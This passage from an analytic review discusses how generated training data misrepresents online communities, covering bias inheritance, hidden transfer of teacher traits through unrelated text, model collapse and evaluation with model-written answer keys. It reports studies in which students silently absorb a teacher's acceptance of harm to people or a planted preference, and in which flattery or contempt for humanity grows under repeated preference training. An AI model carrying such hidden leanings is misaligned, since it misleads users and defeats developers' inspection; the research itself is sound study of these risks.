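The answers in these training sets came from survey respondents, and a model only reworded the questions. The study therefore shows what happens to an unbalanced mix of real opinions rather than generated ones. It also used one majority answer per group, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge hides disagreement among members. Their results suggest that if a generator has already turned a 70 to 30 split into 95 to 5, training could make the student's answers even more lopsided.

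### Training on a generator's biased text

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write text under prompts designed to bring out gender or cultural stereotypes. They mixed this text with real data, making it 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the total, and fine-tuned the same model on the mixture.

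For gender, the real data was 3,600 short biographies from six professions. After training on any of the mixtures, the student became better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both, but the increase was usually larger for men. In a hiring task, the largest disparities came from biographies that Llama wrote under a neutral prompt with no gender cues, so a developer can introduce bias without asking for it.

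GPT-4o-mini moved in the opposite direction. When Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with generated ones, the salaries it recommended rose for women and fell for men. They suggest that its alignment training had made it favor groups that are often underrepresented. A developer can't tell which way the student will move just from knowing that a prompt is biased.

The cultural experiment is closer to demonstrations of a group's views. In one version, Llama answered survey questions as a member of an Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture, and its answers differed from those of real respondents, especially for Arabic and Chinese cultures. Adding 10% or 20% of biased cultural data generally improved the student on loosely related tasks, such as detecting hate speech, but made it worse at tasks directly about prejudice, such as detecting misogyny. In stories, larger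 shares of generated data led to more negative adjectives for Arabic characters and fewer for Spanish ones.

These results show that bias in generated text can pass to a student model, but they don't show that the student's opinions moved away from the community's. None of the tasks compared the student's survey answers with people's. The total amount of data also stayed fixed, so a student that received more generated text received less real text, which may explain some of the decline.

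A comparison with human-written examples would help separate the generator's effect from the effect of training on any examples at all. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, tried this with small models and 51,760 general prompts. One version of each model was trained on a larger model's answers, and another on what Rath calls human-written answers. Both were then asked questions that gave no basis for choosing between two people. The first version was a few points more likely to switch from declining to answer to picking the stereotype, but only where the original model had reliably declined. However, the "human-written" answers came from the Alpaca collection, which a language model largely wrote, so the study mainly compares two generators and provides little evidence about the effect of human-written examples.

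Rath's more useful finding is that when one of the untrained models was asked the same questions again with different random sampling, 27% of its refusals became stereotyped answers. A developer comparing a student model before and after training could easily mistake such random changes for inherited bias.

### Style, and the variety of the answers

Students copy how a generator writes as well as what it says. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that students reproduced their teacher's characteristic sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech on prompts outside their training. If one generator writes the demonstrations for every community, the students may all sound like that generator, even where their opinions differ. A member of r/keto might recognize the forum's advice in a student's answer but doubt that anyone on the forum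 wrote it.

Using several generators seems an obvious remedy. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested it with Databricks-Dolly-15K, a collection of general questions and answers written by people. They trained Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on the human answers, on answers from one other copy or size of Llama, or on answers from four different models. Then they measured how predictable the students' writing was to the original Llama, using perplexity:

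$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\bar{L}}$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is the average loss per word or piece of a word. A perplexity of 2 means the original model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely words. Lower scores mean the student's writing had narrowed towards what Llama would have written.

| Student | Before training | One generator | Four generators | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
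| Llama 8B, trained on small models' answers | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.38 | 2.68 |
| Llama 70B, trained on medium-sized models' answers | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.26 | 2.41 |

Using four generators prevented the narrowing and made the students better at predicting human text than using one did, but it closed less than a tenth of the gap between one generator and human answers. The single generator was always a Llama, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from using four generators and how much from including some that weren't Llama. A test with one unrelated generator would separate the two effects.

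The benefit was mainly in wording. Schaffelder and Gatt report that several sources helped students keep their lexical diversity, the variety of words and phrases they use. Human answers scored 89 for variety of wording and generated ones about 80, where higher is more varied. For variety of meaning, the scores were 0.97 and 0.95, where 1 is roughly the most varied, so extra generators had little loss to repair. This is probably because correct answers to a factual question all say much the same thing. Opinions can differ more, and when Yang and colleagues pooled several models' fan fiction, the pool still missed much of what people wrote. Several generators would probably make a community's demonstrations sound less alike without adding many of the missing views.

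### Leanings that no example states

A developer might read every demonstration, remove the stereotypes and still pass on some of the generator's leanings. Liu and colleagues trained models to favor one group's opinions, then had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test collections, including school mathematics problems. None of these were opinion questions. They then trained smaller models on the answers. Smaller models trained on answers from a model that favored one group sided with that group more often than those trained on answers from a model that favored the other. This held for every collection, every pair of groups and every smaller model.

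Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found something similar with a different trait. They trained one copy of a model to accept risks of harm to people in pursuit of a goal, and another copy to avoid them. Both copies answered science and reasoning questions, and the researchers used only the correct answers to train student models. One student avoided harm in 59% of test scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher, and in 31% after learning from the other. That student came from an earlier generation of models than its teachers, and students from other developers also shifted. The effect was much weaker with a second pair of teachers, and one student barely shifted.

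Part of the signal was in small word choices. At about 2% of positions in the answers, the two teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen left those positions out of training, the gap between students shrank from 28 points to 20 in one model and from 23 to 10 in another. Having a different model rewrite the answers didn't remove the gap.

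A generator can pass on its preferences even when it only rewords real material, as in methods like CultureLLM. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals. They discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning or contained words linked to the animal. A second copy of GPT-4.1 nano, trained on the remaining paraphrases, named the dolphin as its favorite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model without that instruction. The increase was still 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. However, only two of the five animals they tried produced a large effect, and the teacher and student were the same model. A generator told to love dolphins also has a much stronger preference than one with only a vague stereotype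 of Jordanians.

Other work suggests that this kind of transfer is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on number sequences from teacher models that favored a particular animal. The transfer depended on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions given at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in up to 98% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in no more than 13% without a system prompt, close to the 9% before training.

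Nief and colleagues studied numbers and animals, so their result doesn't refute the findings about opinions and harm. But it suggests that hidden transfer is less dependable than learning from the visible content of the examples. The generator's idea of conservatives is explicit in a demonstration written for r/Conservative, so a student can learn it from the text without any hidden signal.

### Generated preferences that worked for real people

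The best case for training on generated examples comes from *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025). Its model was tested with real people, whereas the student models in Community-Cross-Instruct only had to match GPT-4o's answer key. In few-shot preference optimization (FSPO), each training prompt shows a few choices that one simulated user has made between pairs of answers, and the model learns which of two new answers the same user would prefer. A real person can then make a few such choices and get answers adapted to their preferences.

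The simulated users for general questions were 1,500 personas, each starting from an age, a gender and a location. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the average similarity between answers only from 0.96 to 0.94, where 1 means identical in meaning. Singh and colleagues then asked a model to list different viewpoints on a question before writing an answer from each, which reduced the similarity to 0.78. Using several generators reduced it to 0.71.

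Fifty people then made nine choices each and compared answers to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO's answer to the original model's 68% of the time, and to a fine-tuned model's 72% of the time. The fine-tuned model had been trained on responses from the same synthetic collection, so FSPO's success depended on the training method as well as the data. This is good evidence that a model can learn something useful about real users from invented ones.

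Singh and colleagues address the worry that the personas are stereotypes by setting some of their preferences at random. GPT-4o reads a persona's description and chooses which of two answers the persona would prefer. If the description gives no basis for a choice, GPT-4o picks an answer at random and adds a line to the description so that later choices will be consistent. For example, a Swiss financial analyst might be given a love of vegan food. *N* such choices can produce any of 2ᴺ patterns of preference, so they argue that the personas aren't limited to what the model already believes about people.

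This partly addresses the worry, because it stops GPT-4o from filling every gap with whatever seems typical of Swiss analysts. But GPT-4o chooses at random only when it judges the description insufficient. To illustrate different viewpoints on learning to cook, Singh and colleagues suggest a YouTube video for someone younger and a recipe book for someone older. If GPT-4o makes the same association, it will choose based on the persona's age instead of at random. A model also wrote the list of viewpoints, so any view it left out can't be chosen.

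Random choices can also produce groups that don't exist. Suppose 80% of a group's older members prefer a recipe book to a video, 80% prefer a printed guidebook to a travel app, and 75% prefer both. With independent coin flips, only 25% of the personas would have both preferences and 25% would have neither, compared with 75% and 15% of the real people. Barrie and Cerina found that simulated people's attitudes were too tightly connected. Random choices would weaken these connections, but nothing ensures that they would do so by the right amount. Singh and colleagues also regenerated data when the personas disagreed with each other too much. They showed that the added lines made GPT-4o's choices for each persona more consistent, but they didn't test whether the finished personas resembled real people.

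Unrealistic personas may not matter for FSPO. Singh and colleagues borrowed the idea from robotics, where engineers train a robot in many simulated worlds with randomly varied properties so that it can adapt to the real one. An unrealistic persona can still teach the model to adapt to a user's choices, and a real user's choices then correct any wrong assumptions. A student model asked what r/Liberal thinks about a new tax has no such choices to go on, so it relies on what the demonstrations taught it about the group. If they taught it a wrong proportion or an impossible combination of views, nothing corrects the error.

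The questions were different too. Singh and colleagues asked for things like podcast and travel recommendations and left out questions about values, partly because amplifying a bias would do more harm there. On PRISM, the collection of real people's preferences that includes contested questions, FSPO predicted 82.8% of choices, compared with 61.7% for a method that learns one set of preferences for everybody. But the FSPO model appears to have trained on PRISM's own human data, so the result supports the method and not the use of invented users.

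### After the examples are gone

Once a model has been trained on examples that misrepresent a community, deleting the examples does not undo their effect on the model. If the examples were only in a prompt, deleting them would remove their influence at once, though the model would keep any stereotypes it already had.

Correcting a trained student through its prompt may not work well either. Liu and colleagues told their models to disregard earlier instructions and choose the opposing party's answer. This switched only 2% of the answers that had matched Republicans' among models that had leaned Republican throughout two stages of training. The figure was 14% for models that had leaned Democratic throughout and 58% for those that had stayed neutral. These models were trained to answer survey questions but not to follow instructions in general, so an ordinary chatbot might be easier to correct.

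Further training can undo the lean, depending on the method. Liu and colleagues found that a second round of fine-tuning on a balanced set brought every model they tried back to about equal agreement with the two parties. Direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training, changed models little when the new data was balanced. Models with an extreme lean needed a clear majority of examples from the other party. *Value Drifts* (2025) likewise reports that one form of preference training mostly kept the stances a model had learned in fine-tuning, while another strengthened those stances if the new data matched them. A developer who first fine-tunes on a generator's demonstrations shouldn't count on later preference training to correct the model's version of the community's views.

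## Do the distortions grow when models are trained on earlier models' output?

The pipeline in He et al. runs once, and none of the student model's output goes back into training. Reusing that output would create a feedback loop. A developer might use last year's student to generate this year's training examples, since it has already learned about the community. Members might paste the student's answers into the forum, where the next round of data collection would include them. Or a developer might keep updating one model on users' reactions to its own answers.

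A single round of training can pass a generator's faults to the model trained on its output. Experiments have found that further rounds can make the faults worse, leave them unchanged or weaken them.

### How a view can disappear by chance

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) define model collapse as a degenerative process in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, models lose rare content. In late collapse, their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

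In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote a continuation of each short block of that text, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and wrote another, and so on. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text, and later ones were 20 to 28 points worse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When each round included a random 10% of the original text, the models got only slightly worse.

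Shumailov and colleagues blame three kinds of error: samples are finite, models can't represent everything, and training is imperfect. The first is enough to cause collapse without the other two. Suppose 12 members of a community answer a question, and a student learns to give each view exactly as often as they did. It writes 12 new answers at random, a second student learns from those, and so on. If $p_i$ is the share of answers that express view *i*, the chance that two randomly drawn answers express different views is:

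$$D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

On average, a view's share doesn't change from one round to the next. But chance moves it up or down, and this raises the average of its square by $p_i(1-p_i)/n$, where *n* is the number of answers. Adding this up over all the views gives $D/n$, so the expected diversity after one round is:

$$E[D_{t+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) D_t$$

With 12 answers, each round removes a twelfth of the remaining diversity on average, and after ten rounds about 42% is left.

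A view that only one of the 12 members holds has a 35% chance of being missing from the next set and a 51% chance of being gone after two rounds. A lost view never returns, and eventually only one view remains. Shumailov and colleagues show that a view's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so this one has an 11 in 12 chance of eventually disappearing.

Larger sets lose diversity much more slowly. With 1,000 answers in every round, chance would remove only about 1% of it in ten rounds. But *n* is the number of answers to a particular question, not the size of the whole training set. He and colleagues had hundreds of demonstrations per forum, but only one answer per forum to each question. Taken literally, that makes *n* 1, and all the disagreement about that question disappears in the first round. In practice, a student model also learns from answers to related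 questions, so the effective *n* is probably higher.

Xu, He and Cheng (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* that a developer can prevent collapse by making each round's synthetic dataset grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds. In the example, doubling the number of answers every round would preserve about 84% of the diversity indefinitely. If the learning itself is biased, the datasets have to grow even faster.

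### Keeping the old answers

In the loop above, each set of answers replaces the one before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that training collections usually grow instead, with new text added to the old. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, then trained later models on stories that earlier ones wrote. Each generation got worse at predicting the original kind of story when new stories replaced old ones, but later models did as well as the first or better when new stories were added to all the old ones.

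When they instead replaced the old stories with a set of new ones as large as the growing collection, the models still got worse, though more slowly, so the collection's size was not the only reason that keeping the old stories helped. Earlier work had shown, in a simplified mathematical model, that the error keeps growing when new data replaces old. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended that argument to prove that the error stays below a fixed limit when the old data is kept.

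The opinion example shows why. Suppose the developer keeps the members' 12 answers and adds 12 generated ones each round. After *t* batches, a new batch moves the shares in the pool only 1/(*t* + 1) as far as it would if it replaced everything. The loss of diversity depends on the square of that distance:

$$E[D_{t+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n(t+1)^2}\right) D_t$$

The first generated batch removes about 2% of the diversity, the second about 1%, and later ones less and less. Multiplying all the factors together gives the fraction that survives however long the loop runs:

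$$\prod_{k=2}^{\infty}\left(1 - \frac{1}{nk^2}\right) = \frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 - 1/n} \approx 0.95 \quad \text{for } n = 12$$

So about 95% of the diversity remains even after unlimited rounds, compared with 42% after only ten rounds of replacement. The view with a single supporter can't vanish, because the original answer is still in the pool, but its share could get very small. There is about a 5% chance that no generated answer repeats it in ten rounds, and in that case it would be 1 answer in 132.

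Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments are less reassuring about rare content than about average quality. The researchers judged language models mainly by how well the models predicted held-out stories overall, which would hardly change if a few unusual stories went missing. The stories came from TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so even the "original" data came from models. In a test with pictures of faces, models trained with all the earlier data kept still produced men and women but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories, which are roughly comparable to uncommon opinions on a forum.

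Too much generated text can also weaken a model that doesn't collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on all the real and generated data accumulated so far can end up worse than one trained only on the real data. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) concludes from a statistical model that developers should use considerably less generated data than real data.

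How much this matters depends on whether developers discard old data. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) finds eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argues that ordinary practice can avoid the most widely stated scenarios. Many papers with alarming results assume that developers delete all their data after each round and train only on the latest model's output, which the leading laboratories don't do.

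That objection is fair for models trained on the whole web, but it is weaker for a set of demonstrations that costs a few dollars to generate, because a developer who gets access to a better generator could easily replace the old set. Keeping the old set also helps only if it was good. If the generator left a minority view out of the first batch, keeping that batch will preserve the omission.

### When every copy leans the same way

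The losses described so far happen by chance, but many steps in a real pipeline favor particular views, and a larger sample doesn't correct that bias.

Sampling temperature is one example. Suppose a question has two one-word answers, and members prefer the first by 12 to 1. A student learns these odds exactly but writes its answers at a temperature of 0.9, which raises the odds to the power of 1/0.9. The odds become about 16 to 1, and the next student learns those. The table shows how the odds in the training data change if the developer repeats this, assuming each round has enough answers that chance doesn't affect the odds.

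| Rounds | Each batch replaces the last | All batches kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 1 | 16 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 5 | 67 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| 10 | about 1,200 to 1 | 21 to 1 |

A temperature of 0.9 is mild, and few people would notice its effect after one round. After ten rounds of replacement, however, the minority answer falls from about 8% of the data to less than 0.1%. Keeping all the batches slows this decline a great deal but doesn't stop it, because every new batch still shifts toward the majority answer.

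*Data Feedback Loops*, a study of models that learn from records of earlier models' behavior, found that the growth of bias is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. Outputs generated at a temperature below 1 do not behave this way. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* draws on research on human culture, where each generation learns from the last, to conclude that repeated learning tends to strengthen a leaning that learners share at the start.

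Developers often filter generated text to prevent collapse, but filtering can have the same effect as a low temperature. Suppose a filter accepts 90% of majority-view answers and 60% of minority-view answers, perhaps because it scores unusual answers lower. Each round then multiplies the ratio of majority to minority answers by 1.5, so a ratio of 12 to 1 becomes about 91 to 1 after five rounds. Even if the developer keeps every batch in the training pool, a rare view's share roughly halves each time the pool grows eightfold.

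Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. They consider someone who can judge generated data only against a small, unrepresentative sample of real data, such as a hospital that sees only its own patients. Always keeping the items closest to what that sample suggests is ideal drives variety towards zero, even when all the earlier data stays in the pool. The original data becomes a smaller and smaller part of the total.

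The proof assumes that the data follow a bell curve and that the filter compares every answer with a single ideal, which is cruder than most filters. But a developer who has 20 members' answers and discards any generated answer that doesn't resemble them is doing something similar. Keeping only the most predictable text is also similar. Chu and colleagues did this with tweets, though they filtered people's writing and did it only once. As a remedy, Qiao and colleagues broaden the standard of comparison by combining information from several institutions without sharing the raw data, which reduced the loss of variety in their experiments.

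### Does bias grow before other faults appear?

The calculations show that bias can build up, but real models might behave differently. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether it does in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, using 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. They trained the model on the real biographies, had it write new ones, trained it further on those, and repeated this for five rounds. They conclude that social bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. If that's right, a developer who watches only for a drop in quality will notice the bias only after it has grown.

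They generated the biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, the model received the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a real biography and wrote the rest, so people had written nearly half of the text on average. In few-shot generation, it received three real biographies from one profession and wrote a new biography. The sampling temperature was 0.9, as in the table above.

The next table shows the main results. SoFA, a test of gender stereotypes, measures how much the probability of a stereotyped statement depends on which gendered group it mentions. The gender gap is the typical difference, in percentage points, between how often the model correctly identifies men's and women's professions from their biographies. Stereotype preference is how often the model gives a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical alternative, where 50% means no preference.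 MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The last column shows a comparison model trained only on the real biographies, for as many runs as the seeded model had completed by round 4.

| Measure | Start | Seeded, round 4 | Seeded, round 5 | Few-shot, round 5 | Real biographies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoFA bias score | 0.51 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 0.71 | not reported |
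| Gender gap | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| Stereotype preference (%) | 57.8 | 59.1 | 55.6 | 58.8 | not reported |
| MMLU (%) | 42.1 | 33.8 | 32.1 | 24.6 | 34.6 |
| Perplexity | 16.1 | 11.5 | 10.6 | 11.3 | 12.0 |

The SoFA score doubled with seeded generation. The gender gap also grew, and in some professions it grew a lot. In one test, for example, the model had to choose between "nurse" and "physician". At the start, it recognized male nurses 9 percentage points less often than female nurses, and after five rounds the difference was 43 points.

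But the evidence that bias rises before general knowledge falls is weak. The first round of seeded training fits that pattern, with SoFA rising from 0.51 to 0.65 and the gender gap from 13.2 to 15.8 while MMLU barely moved. In the first round of few-shot training, the gender gap also widened, but SoFA didn't change and MMLU fell by 1.6 points. From the second round on, general knowledge was falling under both methods. By the end of few-shot training, the model did no better than guessing on MMLU, and its gender gap had returned almost to its starting value.

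Stereotype preference hardly supports the claim at all. It rose to 61.3% in the first seeded round, then ended slightly below its starting point.

Perplexity is a poor indicator of model quality here. Proskurina and colleagues describe its fall as an improvement, but they measured it on each round's own training text. Generated biographies become more uniform, and uniform text is easier to predict. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested models on held-out stories from the original collection, and those trained only on replacement text got steadily worse.

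After the same number of training runs, the model trained only on real biographies scored 34.6% on MMLU, and the seeded model scored 33.8%. So nearly all the lost knowledge seems to come from repeated training on a small set of biographies, whether real or generated. The gender gap, however, stayed between 11 and 13 points with real text and reached 20 with generated text, which is decent evidence that the generated text widened it. There is no such comparison for SoFA, so some of its rise could also come from the repeated training.

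Proskurina and colleagues also ran a version in which each round started from a fresh copy of the model, so that only the text carried over. With seeded generation, almost all of the damage happened in the first round. The gender gap was 17.5 points after that round and 17.9 after the fifth, and SoFA was 0.66 both times. With few-shot generation, both measures grew over the five rounds, to 18.9 points and 0.73. A developer who starts from a fresh copy each time would probably see slower growth than one who keeps training the same model, but might still be left with the distortions introduced in the first round.

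In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) found that models can lose accuracy and fairness over generations as earlier models' outputs enter the training data.

In *Bias Amplification*, a study of political bias, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 American political articles split evenly between left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist outlets. They then trained it for ten generations on articles it had written itself. Its continuations of political sentences leaned right and moved further right over the generations, even though the original articles were balanced.

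The 2024 version of *Bias Amplification* reported that keeping some of the original articles, or accumulating all the data, effectively reduced both the growing bias and model collapse. The published version (2025) reports that the bias kept growing even when model collapse was under control, and it traces the two problems to different sets of neurons, the small units that make up the model. The later conclusion fits the arithmetic above, where keeping old data almost stops losses from chance but only slows a consistent lean. Still, the result reversed between versions and comes from an old model, so it is weak evidence on its own.

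### Traits that mostly stay the same

The best evidence against runaway bias comes from larger and newer models. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven exaggerated traits, such as flattery, contempt for humanity or superstitious optimism, then had each model write training data for the next. "Idempotent" in the title means that repeating an operation changes nothing after the first time.

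In each round of one set of experiments, the models wrote free-form documents, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, its score rose at least 15 points above the first trained model's. This happened in 12 of 270 runs, and in the rest the trait stayed about the same or faded.

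Training on answers to users' questions gave similar results, and in the few cases where a trait grew, small changes to the setup often stopped the growth. One model became more and more superstitious when it started from 24 examples of the trait, but with 26 examples the trait almost disappeared. Roe and colleagues repeated several cases of growth with different random choices. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts when they kept the same first model, but in only 1 of 170 when they retrained that model as well.

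Growth usually ruined the model's writing too. The superstitious model ended up answering with little but lucky emojis, which any developer would notice.

Preference training was the exception. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimization, and each round started from the latest model. That model wrote the preferred answers, and the original model, which lacked the trait, wrote the rejected ones. Superstition and a mystical, gushing tone grew reliably, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and a tendency to give harmful advice grew very little. Many of the models still wrote coherently, though some of their sentences became very short.

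Imitation trains each model to match the previous one, so the distortions rarely get stronger. Preference training trains the next model to be more like the latest model and less like the original, so each round pushes further in the same direction. When every round started again from the original model, the growth mostly vanished. Continued training alone doesn't seem to make the distortions grow, since Roe and colleagues also kept training one model on its own documents and found no growth.

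This seems to conflict with Proskurina and colleagues' finding that continued training on generated biographies widened the gender gap. The two studies used different models, text and traits, so it's hard to say why. The gender gap in recognizing professions was also a side effect that nobody put into the training data, whereas the seven traits were obvious in every example. Roe and colleagues used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, and they say their results may not apply to training at the scale of the leading laboratories.

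The risky design for a model of a community is one that learns continually from users' reactions. If people who ask for r/keto's view tended to prefer the answer that sounds most like r/keto, each update would push the model further toward sounding like a devoted member. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many preference updates build on one another.

### Why a steady average can hide a loss

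Roe and colleagues measured the average strength of a trait. That is the right measure of whether flattery becomes excessive, but a very poor measure of whether a community's rare views survive.

In the loop with 12 answers, each view's expected share never changes. If 100 developers run this loop, each starting with a view that one member in 12 holds, about 8 will end up with a model that always gives that view, and the other 92 with a model that never does. The average across all the models is still about one in 12, so someone who looked only at that average would miss that none of the models still shows any disagreement.

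A single model's output can also match a community's average opinion without showing the disagreement behind it, as the averaged survey answers in CultureLLM do.

Roe and colleagues also estimated how many plausible next words the preference-trained models were choosing between. This number rose at first as the traits grew, so those models weren't simply repeating one answer. But more varied wording doesn't mean more varied opinions, and the starting examples all showed the same trait, so there was no minority view to lose.

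One of Proskurina and colleagues' biographies shows how easily an unusual view can disappear unnoticed. A real dietitian's biography mentions that she trained in Utah, teaches Pilates and does not believe in diets. Given only its opening words, the model from round 4 wrote about a clinical dietitian who advises clients on weight loss. A judge would presumably agree that this sounds like a dietitian. Repeated training may not have caused the omission, because the model from the first round didn't guess her views on dieting either. But the next model learned from the invented biography, which leaves out her unusual opinion.

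### Communities with little text of their own

How quickly a loop causes damage also depends on how much real text a community has. If 10,000 generated posts were added to a forum with 100,000 real ones, they would make up about 9% of the total, but they would make up half of a forum that had only 10,000 real posts.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position: The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue on these grounds that model collapse will first reach marginalized communities and speakers of less common languages, whose views and expressions are often already rare in the training data. These communities are also the least able to make up for the loss. In one theoretical model the paper uses, cutting a model's error to a tenth takes 10 times as much data if all of it is real, but 100 times as much if a tenth of it is synthetic.

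Cleaning the data can make the distortions worse. One widely used web collection excludes every page that contained any of about 400 offensive words, which also removed pages where members of a group used an insult they had reclaimed.

The argument is plausible, but the direct evidence is slight. Jarvis and colleagues measured how well GPT-2 predicted text in several languages before and after adding generated sentences. They report that less common languages shifted the most, but the largest shifts were for Swedish and Polish, which have far more text online than Albanian does. They call the test preliminary. Most other experiments on model collapse use English text or artificial data, so nobody knows how fast it would affect a small community.

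Jarvis and colleagues also take several objections seriously. Models may stabilize if enough real data stays in the mix, and the most extreme collapses have appeared in small experiments. Apparent collapse could also be a symptom of the unequal resources that communities already had. And a community that refuses to use generated text might become even less visible as everyone else produces more of it. They think some synthetic text about a community is probably better than none, which is reasonable but uncomfortable if outsiders' stereotypes shaped the text.

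*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* describes the danger in general as much less serious. But that conclusion depends on real data being plentiful, and Jarvis and colleagues reply that for many languages and communities it isn't.

One objection is that repeated copying might improve the data. When people learn an artificial language from each other in a chain, it tends to become more regular and easier to learn. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds something similar in simple neural networks, where generations of learners can settle on a well-structured dataset rather than a degraded one. Random errors could also cancel out, since there are many possible errors and none has to become dominant.

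Settling on one option works better for grammar than for opinions. If a language's speakers are split evenly between two plural forms, little is lost when everyone adopts the same one. But when a community is split evenly over a policy, a model that settles on one answer has lost the division it was supposed to learn. Jarvis and colleagues note that even in language, chains of human learners can lose the ability to express distinctions unless something reintroduces the forgotten words.

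## Can the usual checks detect the problem?

Developers normally test a student model before using it. In mathematics they can compare its answers with known solutions, but a community's views have no answer key, so developers often have a language model write one. Researchers call a model-written answer a silver label when a test treats it as correct.

*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind built from 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit forums, including r/keto and r/vegan, r/linux and r/windows, and r/Feminism and r/MensRights. It extends Community-Cross-Instruct, and two researchers worked on both.

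### One model writes the examples and the test

As in Community-Cross-Instruct, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o read batches of 50 comments per forum and write three open-ended questions and two multiple-choice questions, along with each forum's answers. They did this four times per topic, with fresh comments each time. The 347 topics produced 8,328 demonstrations and 5,552 test items. Each test item pairs a multiple-choice question with one forum's silver label.

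The researchers replaced the forums' names with "r/A" and "r/B", which gave GPT-4o less reason to rely on a forum's reputation. This improves on the earlier method, although GPT-4o could probably still recognize r/keto from 50 comments about carbohydrates. The researchers also still asked for questions that the two forums would answer differently.

They then tested 13 models from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows how often four of the stronger ones gave the same answer as GPT-4o. Guessing would match 25% of the time.

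| Model | No information about the forum | Forum named | 12 demonstrations on the topic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.9 | 60.7 | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 53.2 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.5 | 60.9 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.3 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 59.8 |

It's surprising that a model can score 55% without knowing which forum it is answering for. If the two forums' labels differ, a single answer can match only one of them, so such a model can't average more than 50% on those questions. If the labels agree, it can match both. When a share *s* of the questions have the same label for both forums, the highest possible score is:

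$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{1+s}{2}$$

Llama's 54.9% therefore implies that the forums share a label on at least about a tenth of the questions. It also means that a model can get most of the 65% without knowing anything about a particular community, by avoiding options that neither forum would choose. Steering raised Llama's score by about 10 points, and the forum's name alone accounted for more than half of that gain.

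Some scores may have little to do with communities. DeepSeek-V3, a capable general model, scored between 26% and 32% in every setup. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because its training data was mostly not in English. But a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 49% or more throughout, so a problem with the setup or the answer format seems more likely.

Putting the demonstrations in the prompt usually worked better than fine-tuning on them. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 60.7% with the prompt and 56.5% with fine-tuning, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.5% with the prompt and 50.9% with fine-tuning. The smallest Llama scored higher with fine-tuning (37.7%) than with the prompt (34.0%), but it scored 42.1% with no steering. Chen and colleagues suspect that a few hundred demonstrations per forum are too few to train on.

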